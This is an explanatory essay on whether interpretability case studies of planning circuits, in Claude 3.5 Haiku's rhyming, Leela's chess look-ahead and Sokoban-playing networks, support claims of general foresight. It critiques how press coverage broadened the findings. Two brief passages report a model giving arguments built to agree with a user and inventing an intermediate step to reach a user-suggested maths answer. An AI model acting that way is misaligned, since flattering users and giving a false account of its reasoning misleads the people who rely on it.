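# Do case studies of planning circuits show that a model has foresight?

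## What is a planning circuit, and what would a general claim of foresight say?

A planning circuit is a set of components inside a neural network that represents something the network will output later and shapes the steps leading up to it. Researchers have reported such circuits in a few language models, mostly on rhyming couplets and short grammatical tasks. In networks that play games such as chess, they have reported a related mechanism called look-ahead, in which information about future moves influences the present one. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Such findings can easily lead to the much broader claim that the model plans ahead, or has foresight. That claim can mean several quite different things, and whether the findings support it depends on which one is meant.

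### How a language model writes

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. To generate text, a program runs the model on the text so far, draws one token from the resulting probabilities, appends it and repeats. This loop stores no draft of the rest of the sentence, so a later word can influence an earlier one only if the model represents the later word internally before the earlier one is produced.

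Each run of the network is a forward pass. The language models at issue are transformers, which turn every token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and send it through a stack of layers. At each position in the text the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward sublayer (often called an MLP) processes what is already at that position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

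$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer, $L$, the network normalises the vector (LN), multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

Only the final vector at the last position determines these probabilities. But the activity at earlier positions stays available to attention in later passes, so information about a word ten tokens away can be stored at an early position and used at a later one.

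Why training would put it there is less obvious, because training scores each position only on the next token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offered two explanations. In "pre-caching", the network computes something that does not help now but will help later. Training can reward this because later positions read earlier ones through attention, so errors at later positions also lead training to adjust the earlier computations. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help most with the next token also happen to be useful further on.

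To show that pre-caching can occur, they built an artificial task. A two-layer network received a stream of random numbers and, at random positions, had to output a sum of sines, one for each of the ten preceding numbers. Such a small network can easily compute each sine as its number arrives, but struggles to compute all ten at the last moment. With ordinary training, the network learned to compute each sine on arrival, and the researchers could read the sine from the network's activity at that position. They then blocked the training corrections from later positions. In the version where the network had to output the sum 30% of the time, the error rose from 0.003 to 1.03, not far below the 1.26 that a network scores by always answering zero. Small models showed much less pre-caching on ordinary English.

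*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third route, "circuit sharing". A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a feature that training builds for one position can also appear at positions where it does nothing. A trace of a later word at an early position may therefore have no function there.

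### Features, circuits and the ways of testing them

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that responds to a recognisable concept, such as rabbits or the end of a line of verse. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. Single neurons make poor features because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network, such as a transcoder, which imitates the model's feed-forward layers using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units respond to a single concept that a person can name.

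A circuit is a group of features or other components, together with the connections through which they produce some behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one of its examples is a couplet ending in "rabbit". It presents circuits as attribution graphs, in which the nodes are features and the arrows are estimated causal effects for one particular input. The graphs are built from an auxiliary network that only approximates the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original.

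Researchers have several tools for forming and testing such hypotheses. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as the rhyme of the coming line, from the model's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable representation may be epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no causal connection to the output.

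Testing for use takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the activity. There are three in common use.

In steering, researchers add a vector to a model's activity and observe how the output changes. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), for example, Maar, Paperno and colleagues average a model's activity over many lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiply the difference by 1.5 and add the result at a single token. If the next line now rhymes with "pain", that token is a planning site, a position in the text where altering the activity redirects the later output. Success shows that activity at the site can control later output, but not that the model ever computes the imposed state without intervention. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) depends on this distinction.

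Patching replaces part of a model's activity with activity recorded on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving some of its activity, and pasting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less likely, the pasted part carries information about the landmark. A patch can show which components carry the difference between two inputs, but it cannot show what the inputs have in common (for instance, that the answer is a city) or what happens on inputs outside the tested set.

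Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the output changes, the component mattered on that input. A component may still have contributed when the output stays the same, because some networks contain backup components that take over when the usual one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

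### Forward planning, backward planning and "an accountant"

The unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" naturally ends with "an accountant". The noun determines the article before it, since "an" is right only if the next word begins with a vowel sound. A model that always guessed the more common "a" would be wrong here. To get the article right, a model can use a representation of "accountant" that is already present when the text stops at "is".

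*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses sentences of this sort in its experiments and sets two conditions that such a representation must meet to count as planning. Suppose the input is $n$ tokens long and the representation stands for a word $t$.

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at some position $n+k$, with $k$ greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes first.
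- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to output a lead-up that makes $t$ fit.

In the example, "an" is token $n+1$ and "accountant" is token $n+2$. Suppose researchers suppress the representation of "accountant" at the word "is". If the model then doesn't write "accountant", it was using the representation for forward planning. If it also writes "a" instead of "an", it was using the representation for backward planning too. This is about the smallest plan possible, because only one word comes in between.

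A model can meet one condition without the other. On "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing later. That would be forward planning. But the word in between is "is", which the model can predict without knowing the capital, so the representation of "Austin" isn't needed to choose it. Hanna and Ameisen also explain why reading a future word out of the model's activity is not enough to show planning. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but counting in twos requires no plan.

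Maar and colleagues use the same terms more loosely. For them, forward planning is creating an early representation that encodes *properties* of a later word, such as its rhyme, and backward planning is using that representation to generate the words in between. They call planning "successful" only if the representation causally affects the later word and the words in between make that word likelier. If the representation changes those words without making them suit the planned ending any better, the model does backward planning in their sense but fails Hanna and Ameisen's condition. The stricter sense is safer for judging general claims, and it is the one that fits the ordinary idea of preparing for something.

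Next-token training can explain backward planning on this small scale. In the accountant sentence, representing the noun helps the model predict the next token, so training reinforces that representation directly, with no need for pre-caching. This explanation may not extend to longer plans, because representing a noun eight words ahead may do little to help predict the next word.

### What a claim of foresight adds

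We can provisionally define foresight as a standing ability to let represented future outcomes guide present action across an open range of situations. "Standing" means that the ability persists between uses, and "open range" means that nobody could list in advance all the situations in which it works. In the accountant circuit, a represented outcome guides a present choice, which meets only part of this definition. People disagree about how much more than prediction foresight requires. Some would accept a forecast that reliably steers behaviour, while others would also require weighing alternatives or some grasp of the future as future.

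The sentence "the model plans ahead" can be read as at least five different claims, depending on how many inputs, tasks and models it covers. They are listed here in rough order of strength.

| Claim | What it ranges over | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism operated on this input | One input, one model | On that input, the later word and its lead-up turn out not to depend on the representation, with backup components ruled out |
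| The model plans when doing this task | All or most inputs of one task, one model | A fair sample of the task's inputs in which the mechanism is mostly absent (or a single such input, if the claim says "always") |
| The model plans across most tasks | A stated population of tasks and the inputs within each, one model | A fair sample of those tasks in which the model plans in fewer than half |
| The model has foresight as a standing ability | An open range of situations, including new ones, one model | Planning that disappears whenever the situation is unfamiliar, although the model has the knowledge it would need |
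| Models of this kind have foresight | All of the above, across a class of models | One model that belongs to the class and lacks the ability |

The claim about a single input is an existence claim, so one good intervention can establish it despite failures on other inputs. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and add that they suspect similar mechanisms beyond their examples but cannot guarantee it.

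A claim about a whole task needs different evidence from a claim about a single example. If "the model plans when it rhymes" means that it plans every time, one unplanned couplet refutes the claim. If it means that the model usually plans, a single couplet can neither support nor refute it, and testing it requires measuring how often the model plans in a fair sample of couplets. That rate also depends on how the task is defined. A model might plan much more often when writing couplets whose first line ends in a word with few rhymes than when writing couplets in general.

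The phrase "most tasks" has the same problem on a larger scale, because there is no agreed list of tasks to count. If each task counts once, choosing between "a" and "an" has the same weight as writing a computer program. Weighting tasks by how often people use the model for them would give a different answer.

Foresight is an ability, so a model could have it and still plan on few of the tasks people give it. A model could also plan on most familiar tasks without foresight, by using separate tricks that don't carry over to new tasks. Since having foresight and planning on most familiar tasks don't imply each other, the order in the table is only rough. A pattern of failures to plan can refute foresight, but a single failure can't, because a model may not use an ability every time.

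A study can also cover many models and few tasks. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models, but only on rhyming and question answering. Such results can support a claim about what many models do when they rhyme without showing whether any of them plans when it writes a letter.

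## What did the rhyming study of Claude 3.5 Haiku find, and what did its authors claim?

The couplet ending in "rabbit" comes from "Planning in Poems", one of about ten case studies that Lindsey and colleagues carried out on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at every step, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

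The second line has to rhyme with the first and also make sense. A model could improvise by starting the line without regard to the rhyme and waiting until the end to look for a word that fits. Or it could plan by choosing the final word before it starts the line, then writing towards that word. The researchers expected the model to improvise.

### How they traced the rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues traced the rhyme through a "replacement model", in which an auxiliary network with 30 million features replaces Claude's feed-forward layers. For each prompt, they added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce and copied the attention patterns from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, but researchers can interpret only its features, not the correction terms, and the method doesn't explain the attention patterns. This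 matters for a study of planning because attention carries information from the end of one line to the end of the next. The method can show that information moved between these positions, but not why attention moved it.

From the replacement model they computed an attribution graph for the word "rabbit", working back from the output to the features that contributed to it. They pruned the weak contributions and grouped features with related meanings by hand. Important parts of the circuit turned out to sit at the line break, before the second line had begun. Lindsey and colleagues describe this chain:

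1. Features at the word "it" in "grab it" activate features for words that rhyme with it.
2. These activate features for candidate last words, among them "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
3. At the end of the second line, the candidate features contribute to other features that push the model to output "rabbit".

The candidate features seem to be the ordinary ones for those words, which also respond when the model reads about a rabbit. The topic might therefore explain why "rabbit" is active at the line break, since carrots suggest rabbits, but it wouldn't explain "habit", which has nothing to do with carrots. Still, the graph needed testing on Claude itself.

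### What changed when they intervened

The researchers suppressed or injected features at the line break and measured the effect on the last word in two ways. In one test, they gave the model the text up to "His hunger was like a starving", so only the ending could change. In the other, the model wrote the whole second line, 500 times for each condition.

| Change at the line break | Ending, with the rest of the line fixed | Last word, with the whole line written afresh |
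|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | no single ending above 7% | it 30%, the rest scattered |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

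Suppressing "rabbit" is the most informative of these changes because it acts on something the model had computed by itself. After the suppression, lines in both tests almost never ended in "rabbit", but the word could still appear earlier in a line. One sampled line reads "The rabbit knew he really craved it". That is a single example, but it counts against the idea that the features at the line break only carried the topic.

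Injecting "green" shows something weaker, that the line break is a planning site, but the model was not otherwise likely to end this line with "green". The interventions were also strong. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, usually minus ten, rather than to zero. They injected words and rhymes at 5 to 15 times a baseline maximum.

The figures for the whole line do not fit neatly with the account of two competing plans. When "rabbit" was suppressed, the share of lines ending in "habit" fell from 34% to 26%, while the share ending in "it" rose to 44%. Lines that end in "it", such as "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it", repeat the last word of the first line, and "it" is not one of the candidate words that Lindsey and colleagues name at the line break. So even with no intervention, about a third of the sampled lines had an ending for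 which the study documents no planned word.

The researchers also repeated the "green" intervention at one token after another, and it worked only at the line break. They then computed a separate graph for the intermediate word "like". In that graph, the "rabbit" features at the line break were also active, and they promoted features that are usually active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

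In this couplet, the early representation affected both the later word and the words leading up to it, which meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for forward and backward planning. There were six words in between, compared with one in the accountant sentence. The team's method of intervening would automatically produce some of the effects that the graphs predict, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in Claude's actual output. The results above are all changes of that kind, and they are good evidence for the existence claim.

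### Two figures about other poems, and one about the method

The paper also reports three numbers that cover more than the couplet. They measure different things, and none measures how often Claude plans its rhymes.

In a footnote, the researchers say they found planned-word features in "about half of the poems we investigated". They do not say how many poems they investigated or how they chose them. They offer two explanations for the other half: the auxiliary network may have had no features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for a claim about how the model usually writes verse.

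The second figure is a 70% success rate for steering. The team took a random sample of 25 poems, injected "rabbit" or "green", and counted how often the model ended its line with the injected word. Seventy per cent of 25 is 17.5, so the cases are probably the 50 combinations of poem and word, which would make 35 successes. The sample is small and comes from a collection that the researchers don't describe. The scoring is also not entirely clear, because one of the "rabbit" lines they list as a success ends in "a timid hare".

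As with any steering result, the 70% success rate shows that the ending is easy to redirect, not that the model had formed a plan of its own. The new lines also often fail to rhyme. After "There once was a bot named Claude", the model originally wrote "Whose responses were never flawed", but with "green" injected it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". Because the injected ending overrode the task of writing a rhyme, the success rate measures control over the last word and is only weak evidence of how well the model plans towards a goal.

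The third figure concerns the method in general. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and add that this is difficult to quantify. The prompts cover all the paper's subjects, including arithmetic, medical diagnosis and refusals. A prompt counts as a failure if the researchers could not make sense of its graph, which might happen whether or not the model was planning.

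### The limits the authors stated

The researchers present success cases, in which they "managed to learn something interesting", and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. They write that even in these cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published diagrams are simplifications that rest on subjective judgement.

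They also describe a safeguard. They tried to run their validation experiments only after they had settled on a case study, and they fixed the labels and groupings of features before they measured the effect of any intervention. This makes the results for the couplet more believable, since the team did not pick the couplet because its interventions had worked. It does not make the couplet typical. By then they had already picked it for having an interesting graph, and a later experiment on the same couplet cannot undo that choice. (How much such choices distort the evidence depends on the tools and tasks, which a later section takes up.)

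The researchers examined how broadly the model uses some of its other mechanisms. For instance, they searched for their addition features in unrelated kinds of text and measured how many features different languages share. They made no comparable search for planning outside verse, apart from one example of the model working backwards in a maths problem. One of their open questions is when planning in rhyming poetry, metrical poetry, paragraphs and code relies on shared mechanisms and when it relies on different ones. They also ask how planning emerges as models grow, and how a model could represent a plan too complex for a fixed set of features. This makes it hard to read the paper as a demonstration that Claude plans in general.

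### Where the claims grow broader

But some sentences in the paper invite that reading. In the case study, Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "often" activates features for candidate words before it writes a line, and a footnote to that sentence gives the one-half figure. In the introduction, they leave out "often" and write that the model identifies possible rhymes "before beginning to write each line". If they found planned words in half of the poems, they have no evidence that the model does this for each line.

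Shortly afterwards, the paper also stops limiting its claim to poetry. The introduction credits Claude 3.5 Haiku with "signs of forward planning", then states without a hedge that it "performs backward planning". The discussion extends the claim to models in general, which it says "think ahead" about future goal states and use them to choose "goal-maximizing behavior". The support for this is two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the couplet and the maths problem in which a user suggests an answer and the model invents an intermediate result that leads to it.

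Anthropic published a summary for the general public, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), on the same day as the paper. Its headline finding is that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". The next sentence limits the demonstration to poetry. But the summary qualifies the findings listed before and after this one by frequency: Claude "sometimes" uses concepts shared between languages, and "on occasion" gives arguments designed to agree with the user. It doesn't qualify the planning finding this way, although that is the one for which the researchers had a figure, about one half. "Many words" is also generous, since "rabbit" is the seventh word of its line.

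Anthropic then calls the result "powerful evidence" that models trained to output one word at a time may "think on much longer horizons". The "may" hedges this claim, but going from one model's couplets to models in general is still a large step, and the summary contains none of the three figures that would help a reader judge it. The summary also describes the case studies as simple tasks "representative of ten crucial model behaviors", whereas the paper calls them "a biased sample". Perhaps "representative" just means that each task is an example of its kind, but a reader could easily take it to mean typical.

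In the summary, Anthropic concedes that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it reveals may be an artefact of the tools. Anthropic does not mention among these caveats that the team found no planned word in about half of the poems.

Anthropic also reports that the team set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. This makes it less likely that the researchers saw planning because they hoped to, but it is not evidence of how often planning occurs.

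Press reports repeated only some of these limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* applies the finding only to poetry and says the method gives a limited view of the model. But it omits all three figures, and it reports that changing the target words produces "an entirely different poem", which it takes as a sign of "deliberate planning". In the experiments, the model rewrote only the second line. They did not test whether the planning was deliberate, if that means more than that a represented word guided the choice of other words.

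THE Journal's *AI 'Microscope' Reveals the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025) made a bolder claim, that the model was "effectively reverse-engineering entire lines before writing the first word". The study found candidate last words at the line break, not whole lines. Its samples are evidence against whole-line planning, because lines with the same ending could differ completely: without any intervention, the model wrote both "A rabbit's most desired habit" and "His love for veggies was quite a habit". VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* limited its claim to poetry but made it about "these models" rather than Claude alone.

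Some researchers planning follow-up work thought the evidence was much thinner than the coverage implied. On Manifund, a website where researchers raise money for projects, they objected that Anthropic had provided "only a single piece of evidence" for planning, and for a single prompt. This is a fair description of the traced circuit, but it overlooks the 25 poems, which tested only steering. One of the paper's researchers also made a more modest claim than the public summary did. In remarks that appear in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the researcher describes "An astronomer", an example left out of the paper that works like the accountant sentence, and calls it "very, very small scale planning".

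## What did studies of game-playing networks find, and in which positions?

In 2024, before the rhyming study, researchers reported a related mechanism in a chess-playing network. They tested it on thousands of positions rather than one couplet, so a quirk of a single input is much less likely to explain their results. But they chose positions where the network was likely to need look-ahead, so the results are limited evidence of how it plays in general.

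### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines the network with a program that searches through possible moves. They left out the search program, so any look-ahead must happen inside the network. The network takes in one board position and gives every legal move a probability in a single forward pass. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. But it might play this well without look-ahead, by recognising patterns on the current board that usually favour a certain move.

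Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers, and it processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token. It seems to store information about a move mostly on the move's target square, where the piece lands, so the researchers knew where to look for future moves.

The version they studied carries nothing over from one move to the next, so its representation of a later move can affect that later move only by influencing the present one. In Claude, by contrast, the "rabbit" features at the line break were still available when the model wrote "rabbit".

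Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line of play for both sides. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since these probably didn't require look-ahead. They also discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong, because they couldn't tell which future moves the network might be representing in those cases. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

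In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. They looked for signs of the third move in the network's activity while it was choosing the first and found three kinds of evidence.

The first came from patching. For each puzzle they altered the board slightly, for instance by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. Then they copied activity from the run on the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. (A move with probability $p$ has log odds $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$.) In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on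 average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. They also patched the 61 squares that were neither the altered square nor the target of the first or third move. The most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The second kind of evidence came from attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between squares. One head in layer 12 often moved information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. When the researchers set the single number controlling this transfer to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This is a remarkable effect for changing one of about 1.5 million such numbers, although it was smaller in most puzzles.

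They also found heads whose attention follows how knights, bishops or rooks move. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square the rook moved to, which should hide what the rook could do from there. This kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose best line was longer than three moves.

The last piece of evidence was a probe that predicted where the third move would land. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, it compared the activity $h$ on that square with the activity on every square $y$:

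$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V \, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $t_3$ is the third move's target square, and the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ are learned. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. Together with the interventions, this result makes a strong case that Leela looks ahead in at least some positions.

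Jenner and colleagues call their findings an "existence proof" and say they are not claiming that Leela looks ahead in every position. They list four limits. They cannot describe exactly how the look-ahead works. They studied one line of play at a time, so they did not test whether the network compares several. They chose unusually complex positions, so the role of look-ahead across all of Leela's inputs is unknown. Chess may also favour look-ahead more than other domains do.

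The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. That share was 47% before filtering and 83% after. The results were weaker in the other puzzles, so the averages above probably overstate the effect even for Lichess puzzles in general.

### How far ahead, and in what kinds of position?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work on the same network. It groups puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight and rook puzzle belongs to group 112 because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In group 123, all three moves land on different squares.

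The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues had found was the most important head in group 112 but mattered less in the other groups. In groups 122 and 123, patching any single head had little effect. The layer-12 head also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while a different head in the same layer seemed to matter more when it did not. The claim that Leela looks ahead therefore appears to cover several mechanisms, each of which operates in certain kinds of position.

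In longer puzzles, the layer-12 head responded to the same pattern of squares whether it occurred in moves one to three or moves three to five. This suggests that the network can reuse a mechanism at different distances into the future.

Cruz concludes that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead, or up to the player's own fourth move. But the evidence gets weaker with distance. His probe predicted the seventh move with low accuracy, though still better than on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in group 11223 and almost none in group 11233. Seven moves is therefore the furthest ahead that he found a trace of a future move, and it gives little indication of how far ahead the network typically looks.

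Patching showed no significant direct role for the opponent's replies in any of the groups when the replies landed on squares not shared with other moves, although probes could read them. This is odd if the network is working through a line of play, because the third move often makes sense only after a particular reply. Jenner and colleagues saw something similar and suggested that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

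Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. He selected 609 puzzles with two good continuations, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Corrupting the third move of one continuation often made the first move of the other more likely, as expected if the network were comparing them. This partly addresses the limit to a single line of play. But because he chose puzzles that were nearly tied, the result doesn't show how often Leela compares lines in ordinary games. Cruz also concedes that he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

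### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not have noticed cases in which look-ahead works but the network still plays the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such cases in the same network. The figures below come from the revised version of the paper.

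Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens, which feeds the activity of an intermediate layer directly into the network's output stage. This shows which move the network would output if it stopped at that layer. In some puzzles, the correct move came out on top at an intermediate layer, but the final output was a different move. They call these "forgotten puzzles". They found 8,648 of them by applying the filters of Jenner and colleagues but selecting forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones. Nearly half of these end in checkmate.

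They then repeated all three earlier analyses on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important. Removing the single connection in the layer-12 head lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The probe was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles, but the network was clearly still looking ahead in the forgotten puzzles as a group, although we can't tell from these averages whether it did so in every one.

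What replaced the correct move was usually something safer. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, while in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. To find out whether a learned preference for safety was responsible, the researchers took measures such as king safety from an older chess engine, Stockfish 8. For each measure $c$ they calculated how much it would change on average if one played the moves favoured by layer $\ell$:

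$$\Delta c_{\ell} = \sum_{m} \pi_{\ell}(m) \, \Delta c_m$$

Here, $\pi_{\ell}(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change in the measure after that move. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

Steering the network against this preference recovered many of the lost solutions. The most effective version was applied just before the last layer and made the network put less weight on countering the opponent's threats. This version recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

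This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the problem. But on a broader collection of 10,000 puzzles, the steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so part of its success may come from making the network more aggressive. Aggression helps in puzzles because the winning move is so often a sacrifice or an attack. In total, the steered network solved 519 new puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The reported percentages imply that roughly 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten ones, so the problem affects a small share of less heavily filtered puzzles.

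The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the complete network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670. The last layer clearly improves play overall, though it does much more than make play safer. Training did not reward the wrong move, since the search that generates Leela's training targets put 93% of the weight on the correct move when the researchers ran it on the forgotten puzzles. Most likely the network learned a preference that suits ordinary games and also applied it in unusual positions, where it does harm.

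*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict in a newer Leela network. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. They attribute the low initial probability to the network putting too much weight on defence. This is a single position, so it shows only that such a conflict can arise in another network.

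Look-ahead can operate without deciding the move because the network's score for each move combines the effects of many components. Look-ahead may raise the score of a sacrifice while other components raise the score of a safe move by more. In one forgotten puzzle, removing the layer-12 connection reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, a fall of 1.79 in log odds. The same fall would take a move from 50% to about 14%. The connection contributed a lot to the correct move's score, but the move was too far behind for this to change the outcome.

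A causal test of this kind measures how much a mechanism contributes to a move's score. Whether the network then plays the move also depends on everything else that affects the scores. Even if someone showed that look-ahead operates in every chess position, it would not follow that Leela always acts on it. (Whether an ability that is present but blocked still counts as foresight is a question for a later section.)

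### Sokoban and the advantage of a closed domain

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. Three studies examine networks of the same design, called DRC, which learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what each move would do. Unlike Leela, these networks keep a memory from one step to the next, so they can store a plan and carry it out over many moves.

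A program generated the levels, which each have four boxes and four targets. There are 900,000 levels for training and three separate sets for testing. The "unfiltered" test set is like the training levels, while the "medium" and "hard" sets consist of levels that earlier networks had failed to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000, all on unfiltered levels.

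The Sokoban researchers could use unfiltered levels, and look for bad plans as well as good ones, because they took the correct answers for the probe from what the network went on to do. The chess researchers used the best line to decide which future moves to look for, so they needed puzzles that Leela solved.

The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. The predicted pushes usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move. In some examples, the network started with a short route that was blocked and then switched to a longer one. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network evaluates plans, but this evidence comes from selected examples.

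Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used similar probes on hard levels and predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plan, directly from parts of the network's memory that they call path channels. For instance, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means that the player will push a box on that square to the right.

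All three studies also changed the stored plan to see whether the network's moves would follow.

| Study | Levels used for the intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | 200 levels of each of two types, made from 25 handmade designs per type | The player took a longer route in 90–99% of attempts and pushed a box along a longer route in 56–81%, depending on the layer |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 24,000 cases from hard levels | The box moved in the chosen direction in 49% of cases, or in at least one of three alternative directions in 82.5% of a smaller set |
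| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 moves on medium levels | The network made a chosen alternative move in 88% of cases |

In the handmade levels, random changes of similar size sent the player along the longer route about 30% of the time, so the 90–99% is less impressive than it looks, but still far above chance. The 49% from hard levels is lower partly because changes had less effect when they would obviously have trapped a box, so Taufeeque and colleagues counted a success if a change worked in any of the three alternative directions.

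The network's behaviour also fits the idea that it uses its plan. The player sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, although every step carries a small penalty. In the 2024 study, the plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers gave the network six steps to compute before it could move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. This suggests that the network had been circling to gain time to work out its plan.

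The studies differ over whether this planning is a search, meaning that the network generates several plans and chooses the best. Bush and colleagues thought it resembled one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that it was not a search, because they found no representation of how good each plan was.

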